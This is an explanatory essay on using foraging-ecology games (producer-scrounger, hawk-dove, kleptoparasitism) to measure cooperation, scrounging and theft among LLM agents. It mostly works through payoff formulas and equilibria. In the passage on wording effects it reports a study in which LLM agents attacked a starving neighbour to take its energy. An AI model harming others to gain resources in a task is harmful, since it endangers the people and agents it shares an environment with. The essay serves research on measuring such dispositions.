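# Using foraging-ecology games to test how LLM agents share, steal and cooperate over resources

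## Foraging games and what they could reveal about language models

A foraging game is a mathematical model of how members of a group get food when each can either search for it or eat what others find. Behavioural ecologists developed these games to study birds, fish and monkeys. The games are also useful for testing AI systems, because developers increasingly run several large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) side by side, and the models must share a limited supply of computing time or credit.

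Suppose ten birds are foraging in a field where food lies in hidden patches of ten seeds. Five birds search, while the other five watch and hurry over whenever a searcher finds a patch. The finder eats four seeds before the watchers arrive, then the finder and the five watchers each eat one of the remaining six. If every searcher finds one patch an hour, each searcher eats five seeds an hour, and so does each watcher, who gets one seed from each of the five patches.

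The amount of food a tactic yields depends on how many others use it, which ecologists call frequency dependence. With eight searchers and two watchers, a searcher eats six seeds an hour and a watcher eats sixteen. With two searchers and eight watchers, a searcher eats between four and five, and a watcher eats just over one.

This is the producer-scrounger game, in which the searchers are called producers and the watchers are called scroungers. *Switching spatial scale reveals dominance-dependent social foraging tactics in a wild primate* describes the two tactics as mutually exclusive, so an animal watching its neighbours is not searching. *Consequences of multiple simultaneous opportunities to exploit others' efforts on free riding* uses G for group size and p for the proportion of the group that produces. For the birds above, G is 10 and p is 0.5.

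Kleptoparasitism means taking food that another animal has already found or caught, often by force or threat. Frigatebirds do this when they chase a returning seabird until it gives up its fish. The term overlaps with scrounging, and *An asymmetric producer-scrounger game*, a study of coho salmon, uses "scrounger" for fish that steal prey from others in the group. The two are still worth distinguishing by the use of force, because a bird that joins another at a food patch eats what the finder has not yet reached, rather than making it give up food it already has.

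### Where the numbers settle

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can outdo it once most of a population follows it. In *An evolutionary perspective on social inequality and health disparities*, Wells (2023) describes a case in which the finder eats 80 percent of each patch before others arrive. The group is then stable when 85 percent of its members are producing, or searching for food. An animal born with a stronger tendency to scrounge would eat less than its neighbours and, over time, leave fewer young. Wells notes that this split could arise if some animals always search and the rest always scrounge, or if every animal searches 85 percent of the time.

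A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by switching alone. Players can reach one by responding to their own payoffs, without any births or deaths. The computer model in *Information use and resource competition* finds one by giving every animal a random tactic and then letting one animal at a time switch. It keeps the switch if that animal's payoff rises and undoes it otherwise, and repeats this until no animal can gain by switching.

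With the ten birds, that procedure stops at six searchers and four watchers. At five and five, a watcher who starts searching goes from 5 seeds an hour to 5.2, because one bird fewer now shares each patch. At six and four, no bird gains by switching: a searcher who switched to watching would drop from 5.2 to 5, and a watcher who switched to searching would drop from 7.2 to 5.5. The usual ecological prediction is the mix at which both tactics earn the same, here five and five. The two benchmarks differ by one forager, which matters in a group this small, so a tester has to say which one applies.

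Language models do not reproduce during a game, so natural selection cannot push a group of them towards either number. If a group reaches one of these numbers, the models either reacted to the payoffs or were already inclined to the right mix by their training.

### How a language model plays

*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an autonomous system that perceives its environment and acts to achieve certain goals. An LLM agent is a large language model used in this way. A program repeatedly sends the model a description of the environment's current state, and the model chooses the next action. The model only reads and writes text, and the program keeps the score.

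Ilami and Heydari (2026) published the exact text of such a loop in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*. They ran ten copies of one small model through twenty-round games. A fixed opening text, the system prompt, gave each copy the rules and payoffs. Every round, each copy received a message with its own past actions and results, any information it was allowed to see about the others, and a question. It answered with a short machine-readable record of its action and a brief reason. The program read the ten actions, calculated the payoffs and wrote the results into the next round's messages.

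In the seed game, a message might tell an agent that six of the ten foragers searched last hour, that the agent itself watched and ate 7.2 seeds, and that it must now choose to search or watch. The agent replies with one word and a reason, and the loop starts again.

Unlike birds in a flock, ten copies of one model with the same instructions all read the same text in the first round. At that point, they can split into searchers and watchers only because the software picks each word partly at random. In later rounds, they can also split because their histories have diverged. Zhang and colleagues stress that an agent's behaviour comes from the model together with the memory, tools and context around it, so "this model scrounges" is shorthand for a claim about a model in a particular loop, reading a particular text.

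### A prediction that moves

Many of the existing games for testing cooperation between language models have an equilibrium at the lowest or highest choice allowed. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested 41 models on six games in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. In one, ten players each take between 0 and 10 tokens from a common pool of 100, and the program triples whatever is left and divides it equally among them. Taking one more token gains a player 1 but reduces its share of the payout by 0.3, so the selfish choice is to take 10, whatever the others do. A model that just habitually names the largest number on offer would also match that equilibrium.

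The producer-scrounger game is harder to pass by accident because no fixed habit matches its predictions when the finder's share changes. This share is the fraction of a patch that the finder eats before others arrive. When Wells lowers it from 0.8 to 0.4, the predicted proportion of producers, the foragers who search for food, falls from 85 to 45 percent. For a group of ten, the standard formula (finder's share + 1/group size) gives nine producers in the first case and five in the second.

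A tester can then measure how far and in what way a group departs from the prediction. If seven agents search at both settings, they are ignoring the environment. If seven search at the first setting and three at the second, they are following the environment closely but scrounging more than the theory predicts, with two extra scroungers at each setting. Testing only the first setting would not distinguish the two groups, since both have seven searchers where the formula gives nine.

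Other games share this property. One of Ilami and Heydari's six games concerns a bar that is pleasant only when it is not too full, and the right number of visitors also depends on a setting that the experimenter controls. The foraging version adds theft of effort, since the scrounger eats food that somebody else found, leaving the finder with less.

A departure from the prediction isn't necessarily a fault, either. If all ten birds search, each eats a whole patch of ten seeds an hour, twice what each gets when five search and five watch. A group of LLM agents that searches more than predicted therefore eats more than one that plays the equilibrium. The agents might be cooperating, or they might have failed to notice that one of them could eat more by watching while the others search.

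### Skill, disposition and wording

If nine of ten agents keep searching at a finder's share of 0.4, where the formula predicts five, the simplest explanation is that they lack the skill to work out from the text what watching would earn them. Small changes in how the text presents the game can greatly affect performance. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let LLM agents gather energy on a simulated grid. Every model they compared collected two to three times as much when the program described the surroundings as coordinates instead of a map drawn in typed characters. A tester who had used only the map might have blamed the agents' poor foraging on their motivation.

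The explanation that interests most testers is a disposition, a tendency to act in a certain way across situations, wordings and repeated runs. Animals provide clear cases. In *Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds*, Aplin and Morand-Ferron (2017) watched five subpopulations of wild great tits at a feeding task that the birds had to learn. Most birds settled into one role, producer or scrounger, and individuals kept to their role over three years.

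AI researchers have begun to measure tendencies separately from ability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that systems with similar capabilities can perform differently on a task, in predictable ways, because they differ in traits such as risk aversion. Kumar and colleagues make a similar case for cooperation. How a model played their games predicted how well a team of its copies later wrote scientific reports, even after controlling for general ability. Tendency and ability are not perfectly separate, though, because larger models also played more cooperatively.

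A propensity need not be a lasting disposition. The *Battery* moves a model up and down a scale from −3 to +3 by changing its system prompt, so the tendency it measures may come straight from the instructions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that two systems can behave identically throughout a test and still differ in disposition. It proposes pushing a system's behaviour off course for a while, then stopping and checking whether the original behaviour returns in fresh situations that contain no trace of the original prompt. The comparison is a second system that behaved the same way in the test, but only because it was instructed to. In a foraging game, the tester could tell habitual searchers to scrounge for twenty rounds, then remove both the instruction and the record of those rounds and see whether they return to searching. Even a clean recovery would show only that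 the tendency is stable, not that it is good.

The remaining possibility is that the agents were reacting to wording. They may have kept searching because the prompt called the alternative "scrounging", and would have watched instead if it had been called "joining". Prompt framing is wording that changes how a situation is described without changing its rules or payoffs, and its effects can be large. In Masumori and Ikegami's simulation, presenting the situation as a game cut one model's attacks on a starving neighbour from 83.3 to 16.7 percent of trials. Those percentages could come from as few as six trials per condition, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

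*GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tested more models, added explicit numerical payoffs to realistic stories based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, two classic conflicts between private and joint interest. Averaged over 14 models, equilibrium play rose by 7.7 percentage points, and choices that were best for everyone together fell by 10.6 points. *GT-HarmBench* interprets this as a shift towards more self-interested reasoning. But some models may have failed to work out the payoffs from the story alone, in which case part of the shift came from understanding the game better.

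A single score cannot separate the three explanations, because they can produce the same behavior. Experimenters need to vary the payoffs and the wording independently. If the agents can correctly state what each tactic would earn, ignorance is no longer a good explanation for their choices. There is also little reason to attribute those choices to a disposition if they reverse when the same payoffs are described differently.

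### What researchers have tried so far

Searches of preprint servers, the web and the news up to early December 2026 found no published study that runs the producer-scrounger game with language models, though one may exist under another name. They did find a handful of similar experiments, each of which leaves out some essential part of the game.

In *LLM-Foraging* (2026), a language model steers simulated robots that collect resources as a team, and no robot can profit at another's expense. These robots gathered more than robots under a conventional foraging algorithm in 33 of 36 combinations of team size, arena and resource layout. Masumori and Ikegami's agents can kill a neighbour and take its energy, an extreme form of kleptoparasitism, but they face no set choice between searching and waiting to join others' finds. In Ilami and Heydari's discovery game, an agent that tries an unknown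 option reveals its value to the whole group. The others benefit from its effort without taking anything from it.

The closest related work is *From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026), which cites Barnard and Sibly's 1981 paper on producers and scroungers among house sparrows. Ten LLM agents had 100 rounds to find the good options among 25 whose average rewards were unknown. Each round, an agent could look at what one peer had just chosen and earned, and then had to choose an option itself. Looking and choosing drew on the same text budget.

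All three tested models earned 30 to 52 percent less reward per unit of text when they could watch their peers, although the drop was statistically solid only for GPT-OSS-20B. The copying itself was sensible, since in 93.2 percent of comparable cases a GPT-OSS agent copied an option better than the best it had found alone. But the group as a whole tried far fewer options, so there was less to copy. A simple hand-written rule did benefit from watching in the same environment, so the problem lay in how the models used what they saw.

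This resembles the scrounger's problem, since each agent benefits when another does the searching, but it differs from the producer-scrounger game in two ways. First, an agent in Jha and colleagues' experiment could watch a peer and make its own choice in the same round. That is closer to what *An asymmetric producer-scrounger game* calls information sharing, where an animal searches and looks out for others' finds at once. Second, an agent that copies an option gets its reward without taking anything from the agent that discovered it, whereas a scrounger uses up the seeds it eats. Because nothing runs out in the experiment, there is no finder's share for a tester to raise or lower.

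## The producer-scrounger model and the mix it predicts

Three works developed the producer-scrounger model. In *Producers and scroungers* (1981), the house sparrow paper that Jha and colleagues cite, Barnard and Sibly introduced the two roles and reasoned that a flock can settle on a mixture of them. Vickery, Giraldeau and colleagues tied that mixture to the finder's share, which an observer can measure, in *Producers, Scroungers, and Group Foraging* (1991). Giraldeau and Caraco's book *Social Foraging Theory* (2000) set out the version that many later models start from.

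### From one patch to a formula

A group of G foragers has pG producers and (1 − p)G scroungers. Each producer finds patches at a rate λ, so it finds λT patches in a period of length T. Every patch holds F items of food. The finder eats a items, called the finder's advantage, before the scroungers arrive. The finder and all the scroungers then divide the remaining A = F − a items equally. The other producers are searching elsewhere and get none.

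That puts (1 − p)G + 1 foragers around each patch. A producer eats only from the patches it finds itself, so over the period it gets

λT × [a + A / ((1 − p)G + 1)].

A scrounger joins every patch that any of the pG producers finds, but it misses the finder's advantage each time. It gets

λT × pG × A / ((1 − p)G + 1).

Both amounts rise as producers become more common. The scrounger's rises much faster, because it has more patches to join as well as fewer rivals at each one. To find the proportion at which the two are equal, cancel λT and multiply both sides by the number of foragers around the patch:

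a(1 − p)G + a + A = pGA.

Since a + A = F, this rearranges to aG + F = pGF, and dividing by GF gives

p = a/F + 1/G.

This is the standard formula from the first section. The rate λ drops out, so how quickly the group finds food makes no difference in this version.

For ten foragers and patches of 20 seeds, of which the finder eats 4 before anyone else arrives, the formula gives 4/20 + 1/10 = 0.3, or three producers and seven scroungers. If each producer finds one patch (λT = 1), it eats its 4 seeds and shares the other 16 equally with the seven scroungers, for a total of 6. Each scrounger gets 2 seeds from each of the three patches, which is also 6. Other splits of the same group give the following results.

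| Producers | Each producer eats | Each scrounger eats | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.60 | 1.60 | 2 |
| 2 | 5.78 | 3.56 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6 |
| 4 | 6.29 | 9.14 | 8 |
| 5 | 6.67 | 13.33 | 10 |
| 9 | 12.00 | 72.00 | 18 |
| 10 | 20.00 | – | 20 |

If all ten searched, each would eat 20 seeds. At the equal-payoff mix each eats 6, because seven of them scrounge instead of searching and leave 140 seeds unfound. The group therefore eats 70 percent less than it could have.

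The group eats everything it finds, so average intake is p times F, which equals a + F/G at the equal-payoff mix. Here that is 4 + 2 = 6 seeds. If the patches doubled to 40 seeds and the finder still ate only 4 before the others came, each forager's intake would rise from 6 to only 8, because the number of producers would fall from three to two.

How food is divided into patches therefore matters as much as the total amount. *Consequences of multiple simultaneous opportunities to exploit others’ efforts on free riding* gives the example of a group of 20 foragers with about 525 food items, where the finder of a patch always eats the first 2 items. The formula predicts that 45 percent of the group will be producers when the food is in 105 patches of 5, but only 15 percent when nearly the same amount is in 26 patches of 20.

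### What one forager gains by switching

The formula compares producers with scroungers in the same group, but a forager that switches roles changes the group. With three producers and seven scroungers, a scrounger that starts searching becomes the fourth producer and leaves six scroungers. It then eats 4 + 16/7 = 6.29 seeds, a little more than the 6 it had before. The equal-payoff mix is therefore not a Nash equilibrium for foragers that account for the effect of their own switch.

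The mix is stable with four producers because no one gains by switching roles. A scrounger that became a fifth producer would eat 6.67 seeds instead of 9.14, and a producer that became a scrounger would eat 6 instead of 6.29. This holds even though scroungers eat about 45% more than producers.

The gap of one in the first section's ten-bird example is general. Whenever the formula gives a whole number below the group size, the stable split has one more producer than that number, because a scrounger that switches to searching leaves one fewer forager at every shared patch, including those it finds itself.

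Four producers and six scroungers is still an awkward prediction for ten identical foragers, since nothing in the game determines which four should search. If they all have to follow the same rule, the rule must be a probability. Vacus and Korman (2023), in *Enhanced Food Availability can Deteriorate Fitness through Excessive Scrounging*, derived exact payoffs for this case by averaging over every number of producers that chance could throw up. For the worked example, when each of the other nine searches with probability p, a forager that searches can expect

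20 × [0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − p¹⁰) / (10(1 − p))]

seeds, and one that scrounges can expect

20 × 0.8 × p × (10(1 − p) + p¹⁰ − 1) / (10(1 − p)²).

The two are equal at p = 0.317, where each forager can expect 6.34 seeds. This value of p is much closer to the formula's 0.3 than to the stable split's 0.4 because two effects nearly cancel. Searching still has the advantage that a forager who searches leaves one fewer scrounger to share its patch. But the number of searchers now varies at random, which favours scrounging, because a scrounger gains more when unusually many others search than it loses when unusually few do.

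The number of producers would vary from round to round. Two, three or four foragers would search in about 69 percent of rounds. In about 2 percent, none would search and the whole group would get no food.

### Choosing a benchmark

How much the choice of benchmark matters depends on group size. The three calculations give the following numbers of producers when the finder's share is held at 0.2.

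| Group size | Equal-payoff mix | Stable split | Everyone randomises alike (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 3 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 21 | 22 | 21.0 |

An agent in a group of three has no reason to scrounge. If all three search, each eats 20 seeds, while a lone scrounger among two producers eats 16. An agent gains by scrounging only when the group has more than 1 + 2/(1 − finder's share) members, which here means four or more. Experiments with language models often use pairs, and a pair that never scrounged in this game would just be responding correctly to the payoffs.

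With ten agents, the benchmarks still lead to different conclusions about the same behaviour. Suppose four of ten LLM agents search in every round. A tester who expects equal payoffs would count one producer too many and may credit the group with some generosity, while a tester who uses the stable split would conclude that each agent is doing the best it can for itself. With a finder's share of 0.8, the formula gives nine producers but the stable split is ten, so a group in which every agent always searches matches the stable split exactly.

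Which benchmark fits depends on what the agents can know. In the first round, identical copies of one model can split into producers and scroungers only by chance, so the common probability is the fair comparison. Once their histories differ, they can settle into lasting roles and reach the stable split. The equal-payoff mix suits flocks so large that one bird hardly affects how much the others eat. Ecologists usually report this figure, so a tester also needs it to compare language models with published animal results. The tester has to choose a benchmark before seeing the results, because otherwise almost any outcome between three and four producers will look like a confirmation.

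### Foragers that do both

Vickery and colleagues also considered opportunists, which search and watch at the same time, though usually less well than specialists. At the equal-payoff mix in the worked example, full-time producers and full-time scroungers each get 6 seeds. An opportunist that finds 60 percent as many patches as a producer, and reaches half of the patches that others find, gets about 3.6 + 3 = 6.6. If it found only 40 percent as many, it would get about 5.4, less than either specialist. By this rough arithmetic, opportunists can spread when the two percentages add up to more than 100.

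At the extreme, an agent can watch others without searching any less, and every agent does both fully. The group then finds all 200 seeds and each member eats 20 on average, so the conflict disappears. Jha and colleagues' agents were close to this extreme. A program meant to run the producer-scrounger game has to make an agent give up its search in order to watch.

### How long a patch lasts

The classic formula assumes that only one patch is open at a time. That is reasonable if finds are very rare or if the group empties a patch almost at once. When patches last longer, several are open together and the scroungers have to spread out among them. Each finder then shares with fewer others. The generalised formula in *Consequences of multiple simultaneous opportunities to exploit others’ efforts on free riding* is

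p = a/F + k/G,

where k is the average number of patches open at once. Setting k to 1 recovers the original. More open patches mean more producers and less scrounging (the paper's abstract has this the wrong way round, but its equation and text agree).

The number of open patches itself depends on how many foragers are searching. If each producer has a probability f of finding a patch in a given step, then k = pGf, and substituting this into the formula gives

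p = (a/F) / (1 − f).

Group size no longer appears in the formula. In the worked example, the predicted proportion of producers is still 0.3 if the chance of finding food is one in three, and 0.25 if it is one in five. Under the classic formula, there would be five producers in a group of 20 and 21 in a group of 100, so the proportion falls towards the finder's share as groups grow. With overlapping patches, the proportion doesn't change with group size unless producers help or hinder one another's searching. The way food is packed into patches also matters more. For the 20 foragers with about 525 food items, the proportion of producers now falls from 54 percent with small patches to 11 percent with large ones, compared with a fall from 45 to 15 percent under the classic formula.

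Very short-lived patches also change the prediction, by raising the effective finder's share. Suppose half of all patches blow away after the finder has eaten its 4 seeds and before anyone else arrives. The leftovers are then worth 8 seeds on average instead of 16, so the effective finder's share is 4/12, and the formula gives 0.43 instead of 0.3. A tester who puts a time limit on patches therefore changes the finder's share, perhaps without meaning to.

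The generalised formula was checked in a simulation where foragers followed a crude rule. A forager that had just eaten kept its tactic. A scrounger that got nothing immediately switched to searching, while a producer switched to scrounging only after several empty steps in a row. The foragers changed tactics in the directions the formula predicts, although the mix fluctuated over time.

Afshar and Giraldeau (2014), in *A unified modelling approach for producer-scrounger games in complex ecological conditions*, simulated foragers that learn. Each forager keeps an estimate of each tactic's payoff and updates it with every new result. Groups of these foragers reproduced almost every prediction and experimental result that ecologists had published about the game, including the effects of group size, patch richness and the costs of searching and joining. The theory is based on natural selection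 acting on fixed types over generations, so this finding gives some support for applying it to players that adapt only within a game. Only an experiment can show whether a language model adapts in a similar way.

### Hunger and the time of day

The analysis so far has covered only average intake, but real animals also have to avoid starving, and the two tactics carry different risks. At the equal-payoff mix of three producers and seven scroungers, a producer gets 6 seeds from each of its own finds, while a scrounger gets 2 seeds from every producer's find. If finds come at random and each producer averages one per period, a producer has a 37 percent chance of eating nothing in a period. A scrounger has a 5 percent chance, because it eats nothing only when all three producers find nothing. A producer is also more likely to eat a lot, with a 26 percent chance of getting at least 12 seeds, compared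 with about 8 percent for a scrounger.

This difference probably explains a result in *Daily Patterns of Optimal Producer and Scrounger Use under Predation Hazard* (Barta and Giraldeau, 2000). In the paper's model, each choice a forager makes depends on the hour and its energy reserves. An animal with low reserves should prefer to scrounge early in the day but search late in the day. In the morning, a hungry bird mainly needs to avoid an hour without food, but at dusk, a bird that is far short of what it needs has to gamble on a large find.

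In this model, being able to scrounge can improve the average group member's chance of surviving the day when food is rich and clumped. Danger from predators has only weak effects on how much the foragers scrounge.

A simulation whose LLM agents have an energy level and die if it falls too low therefore needs this kind of prediction. A researcher using the simple formula would interpret a starving agent's switch from searching to scrounging as a change of character, when it may be the sensible response to the risk.

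### Rank and kinship

The basic model divides leftovers equally. If a dominant animal can take more than its share, that advantage favors scrounging, because a scrounger can use it at every patch it joins. If dominance yields one extra seed per shared patch, a scrounger that joins three patches gains three extra seeds, while a producer that shares only its own find gains one. Barta and Giraldeau (1998), in *The effect of dominance hierarchy on the use of alternative foraging tactics*, calculated the Nash equilibrium for small groups with a ranking. They found that dominants mostly scrounged and subordinates mostly produced, but only when differences in competitive ability were strong. The strength of those differences likely depends on how easily an animal can defend the food, which models of stealing address.

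Natural selection favours helping relatives because they carry many of the same genes, and a full sibling's meal counts for half as much as one's own. If the ten foragers in the worked example were full siblings, the stable number of producers would rise from four to eight. A scrounger that became the eighth producer would lose 18.7 seeds, but its siblings would gain 38.7 between them, and half of that is slightly more than the loss. A scrounger that became the ninth would lose 30.7 seeds and its siblings would gain 50.7, half of which is less than the loss.

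That calculation considers only the scrounger's side. Mathot and Giraldeau (2010), in *Within-group relatedness can lead to higher levels of exploitation*, pointed out that the victim's side matters too. An animal loses less when the scrounger is a relative, because they share genes, so it may tolerate more scrounging from kin than from strangers. Groups of kin could then show more scrounging than groups of strangers. This cannot happen in the basic model, because a producer cannot keep anyone away from its patch. The effect of relatedness therefore depends on who controls access to the food.

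### When more food leaves everyone worse off

In the classic game, richer patches always help at least a little. Vacus and Korman showed that they don't always help when there are two kinds of food. In their example, animals pick fruit from trees. Producers pick both high and low fruit, while scroungers pick only low fruit and watch the ground for what others drop. Whoever picks fruit eats the finder's share, and the rest falls and is split equally among the picker and all the scroungers.

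For three animals, their equations can be worked through by hand. In this example, the high fruit is worth 1 to each producer and the finder's share stays at 0.2. The table shows how the equilibrium changes as low fruit becomes more plentiful.

| Low fruit per animal | Probability of producing | Each animal eats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.875 | 0 | 0.875 |

The amount of low fruit has more than tripled, but every animal eats 30 percent less. Each increase makes scrounging slightly more attractive, so the animals pick less of the high fruit and lose more food that way than they gain from the extra low fruit. If the low fruit kept increasing, intake would rise again, but it would exceed the original 1.25 only once the low fruit alone was worth more than 1.25.

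Vacus and Korman proved that the decline occurs for three animals whenever the finder's share is below one half, and their simulations show it for four. With ten foragers and a finder's share of 0.2, however, their equations give no decline, although adding low fruit worth 0.2 per animal raises each one's intake by less than 0.04. The effect also requires that a producer's own payoff depend on the number of scroungers. If the producer ate its finder's share and took nothing from the ground, more food could never reduce anyone's intake.

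They found the same reversal among imaginary workers who choose between effort and coasting. In a team of four, raising every worker's productivity could lower both their payoffs and the team's total output, because more of them coasted. This happened when extra salary brought less and less satisfaction, but not when satisfaction rose in proportion to salary. In a test with language models, average earnings are therefore a poor measure of how well a group plays, since a group that earns less after the tester enriches the environment may have followed its incentives perfectly.

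### Exploiting a search and neglecting a stock

Scrounging is a kind of free-riding, which people usually associate with the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but when both defect, both end up worse off than if neither had. Many games about shared stocks, including Kumar and colleagues' token pool, have the same structure, so a selfish player can choose what to do without knowing anything about the group.

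A selfish forager's best choice depends on what the others do. Among nine producers, it earns 72 seeds by scrounging and 20 by searching. Among nine scroungers, it earns nothing by scrounging and 5.6 seeds by searching. This makes the game more like Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way but would rather give way than crash. Unlike universal defection in the prisoner's dilemma, universal scrounging is unstable, because the first forager to start searching gains by it.

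A tester therefore has to know what the rest of the group was doing at the time to interpret a single choice to search or scrounge. An agent that scrounges may be exploiting the others, or it may be in a group that already has too many producers, where any self-interested player would scrounge. Likewise, an agent that searches is not necessarily being kind. In a common-pool game, by contrast, an agent that takes the maximum is acting selfishly whoever it plays with.

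Competition over finding food can also lead to too much searching, which never happens in the producer-scrounger game. *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) modelled two simulated learners that start beside a small known reward, with a larger one hidden some distance away. If both are at the same reward, they split it. At equilibrium, both explore, both stay, or one does each, depending on the size and distance of the hidden reward. Often the pair would earn most in total if one explored and the other stayed, yet each adjusts to the other until both explore or both stay. Letting a learner announce that it had reached the distant reward removed many of the cases in which both explored. The rewards never run out, so the learners lose only travel time and the chance to have a reward to themselves.

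Scrounging may benefit a group when its food can run out. *Consequences of multiple simultaneous opportunities to exploit others’ efforts on free riding* points out that scroungers slow a group's use of its resources. Suppose the field in the worked example regrows 80 seeds per period. Ten producers would take 200 and soon strip it bare, while four producers and six scroungers would take exactly 80. The producer-scrounger formula leaves this out because it assumes a constant food supply. If a tester lets the food run down, an agent that stops searching could be living off the others or sparing the stock, and its choice would look the same either way.

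## Models of stealing and defending food

Unlike producers in the basic producer-scrounger game, many real animals can defend the food they find, so a thief may have to fight for it. Fights take time and energy and sometimes cause injury. The thief has to decide whether the food is worth a fight, and the owner has to decide whether to resist.

*A game-theoretic model of kleptoparasitic behavior in polymorphic populations* (Broom, Luther and colleagues, 2008) cites a 1979 review by Brockmann and Barnard, which found food theft much more common in some orders of birds than in others, and especially common among seabirds. *A continuous ideal free distribution approach* (Reding, Kelley and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Arctic skuas, which intercept auks flying back to their nests with fish. A fish is valuable enough to fight over, and the auk has to carry it in plain view long enough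 for a skua to reach it. Theft by force also requires thieves to meet owners often, as they do around a busy nesting site.

### Hawks and doves

The standard model of a fight over food is the hawk-dove game. Two animals meet over an item worth V. A hawk always fights for it. A dove gives way to a hawk and splits the item with another dove. When two hawks meet, one gets the item and the other loses C, so each can expect (V − C)/2. *A Hawk-Dove game in kleptoparasitic populations* (Broom, Luther and Rychtář, 2007) sets out these payoffs, and the table adds the values for V = 4 and C = 10.

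| | Meets a hawk | Meets a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk gets | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| Dove gets | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

If a proportion h of the population are hawks, the two strategies earn the same when

h(V − C)/2 + (1 − h)V = (1 − h)V/2,

which simplifies to h = V/C. With V = 4 and C = 10, the stable proportion of hawks is 40 percent. At 30 percent, a hawk averages 1.9 and a dove 1.4, so hawks increase. At 50 percent, a hawk averages 0.5 and a dove 1, so hawks decline. If V is larger than C, being a hawk pays whatever the others do, and the whole population fights.

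At the stable mix, each animal averages 1.2, compared with 2 in a population of only doves. More valuable food can lower the average payoff. If V doubles to 8 while C stays at 10, the share of hawks rises to 80 percent and the average falls to 0.8, because 64 percent of meetings are fights between hawks, up from 16 percent. The average payoff peaks when V is half of C and declines as V rises further toward C.

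The mix is also a weak guide to what any one animal should do. Sun and Guo (2026), in *State-Robust Nash Predictions in Population Games*, point out that hawks and doves earn the same at only one proportion of hawks, so a tiny error about that proportion changes the best choice. In the example, an LLM agent that believes 39 percent of the others are hawks should always fight, and one that believes 41 percent are hawks should never fight. Either would lose only about 0.05 per meeting by choosing wrongly. Near the mix, one agent's choices therefore reveal very little about its character, and the proportion of hawks across the whole group is the better measure.

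### Fighting over a finder's patch

The hawk-dove game starts after an animal has found food. In a foraging group, animals have to find the food first, and the prospect of a fight over it changes how many of them search.

In the earlier example of ten foragers, where the finder ate 4 of a patch's 20 seeds before sharing, the stable split was four producers and six scroungers. Suppose that producers now always defend their patches. They fail to keep anyone out, but in each defence the producer and every scrounger each use one seed's worth of energy. This reduces scrounging, and the stable split becomes five producers and five scroungers. The group now finds 100 seeds instead of 80, but fighting uses 30 seeds' worth of energy, so the net gain is 70 seeds, 10 fewer than without defence.

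A finder may not always defend its food, however, because it has already eaten and what remains may be worth less to it than to a hungry newcomer. If the value of a meal grows with the square root of its size, the remaining 16 seeds are worth 4 to an animal with an empty stomach but only about 2.5 to a finder that has eaten 4. If fighting takes away 3 units of value, the newcomer could still gain by attacking, while the finder could do better by giving up the seeds.

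Dubois and Giraldeau (2005), in *Fighting for resources*, make a related objection to earlier models, which assumed that an animal deciding whether to take food faces the same economic choice as one deciding whether to keep it. They analysed the two decisions separately, and also distinguished how often aggression occurs in a group from how aggressive its members are.

| What increases | Frequency of aggression | Aggressiveness of individuals |
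|---|---|---|
| Group size | Rises, then falls | Falls slightly |
| Density of food clumps | Rises | Rises |
| Richness of each clump | Rises, but ever more slowly | Falls when clumps are very rich |
| Danger from predators | Rises slightly | Rises |

In very rich clumps, the frequency of attacks and the aggressiveness of individuals move in opposite directions. The number of attacks in a group of LLM agents could therefore rise while each agent becomes less inclined to attack, because the agents have more opportunities. The program should record every opportunity to steal, including those the agent passes up. Dubois and Giraldeau concluded that most existing experiments agreed with their model, but that nobody had yet directly tested its predictions about frequency and aggressiveness.

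### Measuring a fight in minutes

Biologists have struggled to test the hawk-dove game on animals because V and C are difficult to measure (Galanthay, Křivan and colleagues, 2023, *Evolution of Aggression in Consumer-Resource Models*). *Evolutionarily Stable Stealing* (Broom and Ruxton, 1998) avoids this problem by expressing everything in time. Its foragers search for food, handle an item before eating it, or fight over one. Food items can't be shared, and the only cost of a fight is the time it takes up for both animals.

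A searcher that meets an owner can challenge it or keep searching. Suppose searching turns up an item every 10 minutes on average, a fight lasts 3 minutes, and each side has an even chance of winning. A searcher that ignores the owner can expect to wait 10 minutes for food. If it challenges, it spends 3 minutes fighting and then, half the time, has to start searching again. Its expected wait is then 3 + 10/2 = 8 minutes, so it should challenge. If searching took only 5 minutes on average, the expected wait after a challenge would be 3 + 5/2 = 5.5 minutes, so it should keep searching.

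Broom and Rychtář (2010), in *Kleptoparasitic melees*, give the exact condition. Stealing pays only if

rate of finding food × mean length of a fight < 1/2.

If fights last 3 minutes, the threshold is one item every 6 minutes. The model has no stable mix of challenging and not challenging, so everyone should challenge at every opportunity when food is slightly scarcer than that, and nobody should when it is slightly more plentiful. Broom and Ruxton concluded that a small ecological change can cause a dramatic change in aggression. Similarly, an LLM agent that starts attacking as food runs short may only have crossed a threshold.

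The threshold does not depend on how many others steal, so when stealing pays, the choice resembles a prisoner's dilemma and everyone ends up eating less. Equations restated by Hadjichrysanthou, Broom and Rychtář (2017), in *Models of kleptoparasitism on networks*, show how much less. Let r be the rate of finding food, T the handling time, t the mean length of a fight, and m the rate at which a searcher would meet owners if every other animal held food. The proportion of animals handling food, H, then satisfies

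2tmH² + (1 + rT)H = rT.

With r = 0.1 per minute, T = 5, t = 3 and m = 0.5, about 23 percent of the animals are handling food at any moment, 46 percent are searching and 31 percent are fighting. Each eats 2.7 items an hour, compared with 4 if nobody stole.

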